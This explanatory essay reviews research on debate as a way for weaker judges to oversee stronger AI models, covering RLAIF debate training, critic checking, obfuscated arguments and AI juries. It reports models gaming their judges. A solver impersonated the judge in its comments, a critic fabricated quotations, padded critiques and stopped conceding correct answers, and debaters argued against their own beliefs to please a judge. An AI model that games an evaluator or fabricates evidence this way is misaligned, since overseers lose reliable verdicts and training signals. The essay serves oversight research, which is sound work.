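Debaters can help a judge simply by quoting a story the judge can't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But on the tasks with nothing hidden, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly, and mainly when the judge couldn't see the text.

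All these experiments measured accuracy with two copies of the same debater. An unequal contest is riskier. For example, Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes research by two academics in Ireland in which skilled advocates could talk AI judges into a verdict.

### Training against a fixed judge

Since 2024, researchers have trained much more capable debaters. The most detailed results come from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a Google DeepMind team. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

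In the experiment, a solver called Alice answered a competition-style mathematics problem and a critic called Bob attacked the solution. A weaker AI judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The team trained one model to play both roles and kept the judge fixed. For comparison, they trained a second model to play only Alice, with no critic. They used the answer key only to train a third model, which shows roughly how well the others could have done.

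| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, AI judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, AI judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of an answer key. Two percentage points is a small gain, but the difference grew as training continued, because accuracy fell after its peak when Alice trained alone and held steady when she trained with Bob. This matters most on tasks with no answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

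Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as the critic, Alice did not develop this trick, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

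Debate slowed the decline in the judge's reliability but did not stop it. The team measured reliability as the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. It fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer with Bob. The researchers say reliability was maintained throughout training, but they also compare how quickly it degraded in different debates, including the standard one.

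Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more by getting them rejected, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his criticisms identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials with no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length.

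This is judge hacking, a term that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* takes from Voudouris and colleagues (2026). The DeepMind team thinks debate training probably produces it by default. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept it under control, but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The team also cites similar work in which critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections even as the solutions improved.

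Debate can produce a better solver even when the critic fools the judge so often that nobody should rely on the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge would accept 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and Bob's bluffing as the critic cuts these figures to 50% and 20%. The verdicts are now much less useful, because the judge rejects half of the right solutions. But Alice's right solutions are still 30 percentage points more likely to be accepted than her wrong ones, and training mostly responds to such differences, so her solutions can still improve.

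The team saw something like this when they weakened the judge by making it answer in fewer than 50 words with no private reasoning first. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But she also learned to use capital letters and make accusations against Bob in her rebuttals.

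### Checking a critic or taking its word

A critic helps only if it has knowledge that the judge lacks but can use. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it considered wrong, as can happen in the usual kind of consultancy, so the comparison was fairer.

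The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they identify right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
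| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

(The range for the third pair reflects two different sets of instructions to the judge.)

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in these pairs accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less once a critic was present, and summarised its opinion instead of testing it.

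Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers report that the three successful pairs also improved on mathematics, and conclude that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that such a threshold might exist.

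If these findings also apply to people, more capable AI will make one condition easier to meet and the other harder. A critic that knows far more than its human judge can tell the judge many things the judge doesn't know. But the more its criticism depends on things the judge can't follow, the more the judge has to trust the critic.

A single critique helped judges almost as much as a full debate. In the pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not they saw the later rounds. That seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, in which a rebuttal helped the weakened judge. A likely explanation is that Elasky and colleagues' critics were not trained to win and were free to agree, so they rarely made up objections and a rebuttal had little to correct. Rebuttals are more useful when the critic has learned to bluff.

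### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debaters themselves could give the truth an advantage if they argue badly for things they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in four models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked each model about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, several times and in different words, and kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another in front of an AI judge, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it.

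All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when a different AI model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt that the comparison with humans holds.

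Another explanation is that the debate judge shared the debaters' opinions. It picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues think its own beliefs played a substantial part. AI models learn from much the same text, so the judge probably often shares a debater's view. Debaters would then win more often when arguing for their own view, even with worse arguments.

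Even if sincere arguments do have an advantage, it would favour the truth only where the models' beliefs are true. This experiment couldn't test whether it does, because the questions had no agreed answers. Two copies of a model will normally share its mistakes, and on questions where the model is mistaken, both would argue better for the wrong answer. In the simple model of judging, t would be negative on those questions, and more skilful debaters wouldn't fix that.

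When the models could choose which side to defend, they often argued against their own beliefs if the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with them. They rarely did this when they knew nothing about the judge.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the examples so far, the honest debater has at least known what was wrong with the opponent's case. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a harder situation, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find.

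Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 92, so she splits those numbers into short ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob only has to point to the last range, which contains 89, because 8,633 is 89 × 97.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two huge primes. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and again claims that none contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. So he knows that one of Alice's 1,000 claims is false, but not which one. If he challenges one at random, he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so questioning her won't help.

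In this case, the judge could run the quick test too, but there may be no such test for a long argument that a new drug is safe or that an AI system is trustworthy. The judge then has no good policy. Accepting an argument whenever the critic can't locate a flaw lets false arguments like Alice's win, but rejecting an argument whenever the critic insists there is a flaw somewhere would defeat long arguments that are sound.

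*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a different task for Bob. He no longer has to find the false step, only to say how likely each step is to be true. The debate works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate moves on to that claim.
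4. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check.

Bob does well if his probabilities are accurate, and Alice does well if she can show that they aren't. For the 600-digit number, Bob can say that each range is 99.9% likely to contain no factor. Alice can't show that he is wrong about any particular range, because she doesn't know where the factor is. But a long argument needs more certainty than that at each step. If the risks were independent, 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% likely to be true would have only about a 37% chance of all being true.

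*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) sets out several assumptions behind the protocol's guarantees. One is that the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion much. Alice's argument about the 600-digit number rightly fails this test. But an honest prover also needs a stable argument, and some true claims may not have one. A long mathematical proof, for instance, can collapse because of a single wrong step. The guarantees also require that Alice can break her claim into pieces the judge can check, and that Bob learns to give the best possible estimates.

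Guan and Hou tried to train models to follow the protocol on reading-comprehension questions. The debates did not become reliably truthful. Instead, the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the exchange became uninformative. They blame a mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find, and argue that a lack of scale doesn't fully explain the failure. However, their models had only about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The experiment shows that the protocol doesn't work automatically, but it is weak evidence of how a capable model would do.

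*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even if the debaters make only accurate statements and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debaters can still influence what else the judge comes to believe. For example, two systems could debate whether a nuclear power station would create 10,000 jobs. The judge could answer that question correctly and still leave with an impression of nuclear power that a debater strategically chose to give.

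### Would a jury be harder to hack?

A debater that trains against one judge can learn that judge's particular weaknesses. Juries might make this harder, because a trick would have to work on most of the jurors to win. In the experiment that trained small debaters, a second AI judge ranked the debaters almost the same way as the first (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to appeal to the first judge in ways that worked less well on the second.

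*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, which is the theoretical case for juries. The theorem explains the earlier example of 11 judges, where voting helped if each judge was more likely to be right than wrong and did harm if not. It assumes that jurors make their mistakes independently.

For judge hacking, the important question is whether a trick fools different jurors independently. The figures below are for an invented jury of nine.

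| Trick | Chance of fooling one juror | Chance of fooling the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Fools jurors independently | 30% | 10% |
| Fools all of them or none | 30% | 30% |
| Fools jurors independently, but more often than not | 60% | 73% |

A jury protects well against the first kind of trick, gives no protection against the second, and does worse than a single judge against the third. Training would therefore favour tricks that exploit weaknesses most jurors share, such as a preference for longer arguments, and adding more jurors with the same weakness would not help.

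AI jurors seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors make a panel of nine AI models worth only about two independent judges. Asking the same judge repeatedly can help a little, because some of its errors are random. In Khan and colleagues' debates, taking the majority of several verdicts from one AI judge raised its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The same method slightly lowered accuracy when the judge heard from a lone consultant instead of opposing debaters.

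Human jurors differ more from one another, and the panels that judged the technology debates did about as well as independent voters would have, but the debaters hadn't trained against those panels. Jurors who read the same debate also depend on the same selection of evidence. If both debaters leave out an important fact, every juror will miss it. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes with online juries, lists evidence shaped by one party among the causes of correlated errors among jurors. Letting jurors question the debaters separately, or giving each a different debate on the same question, might make their mistakes more independent, but each verdict would take much more work.
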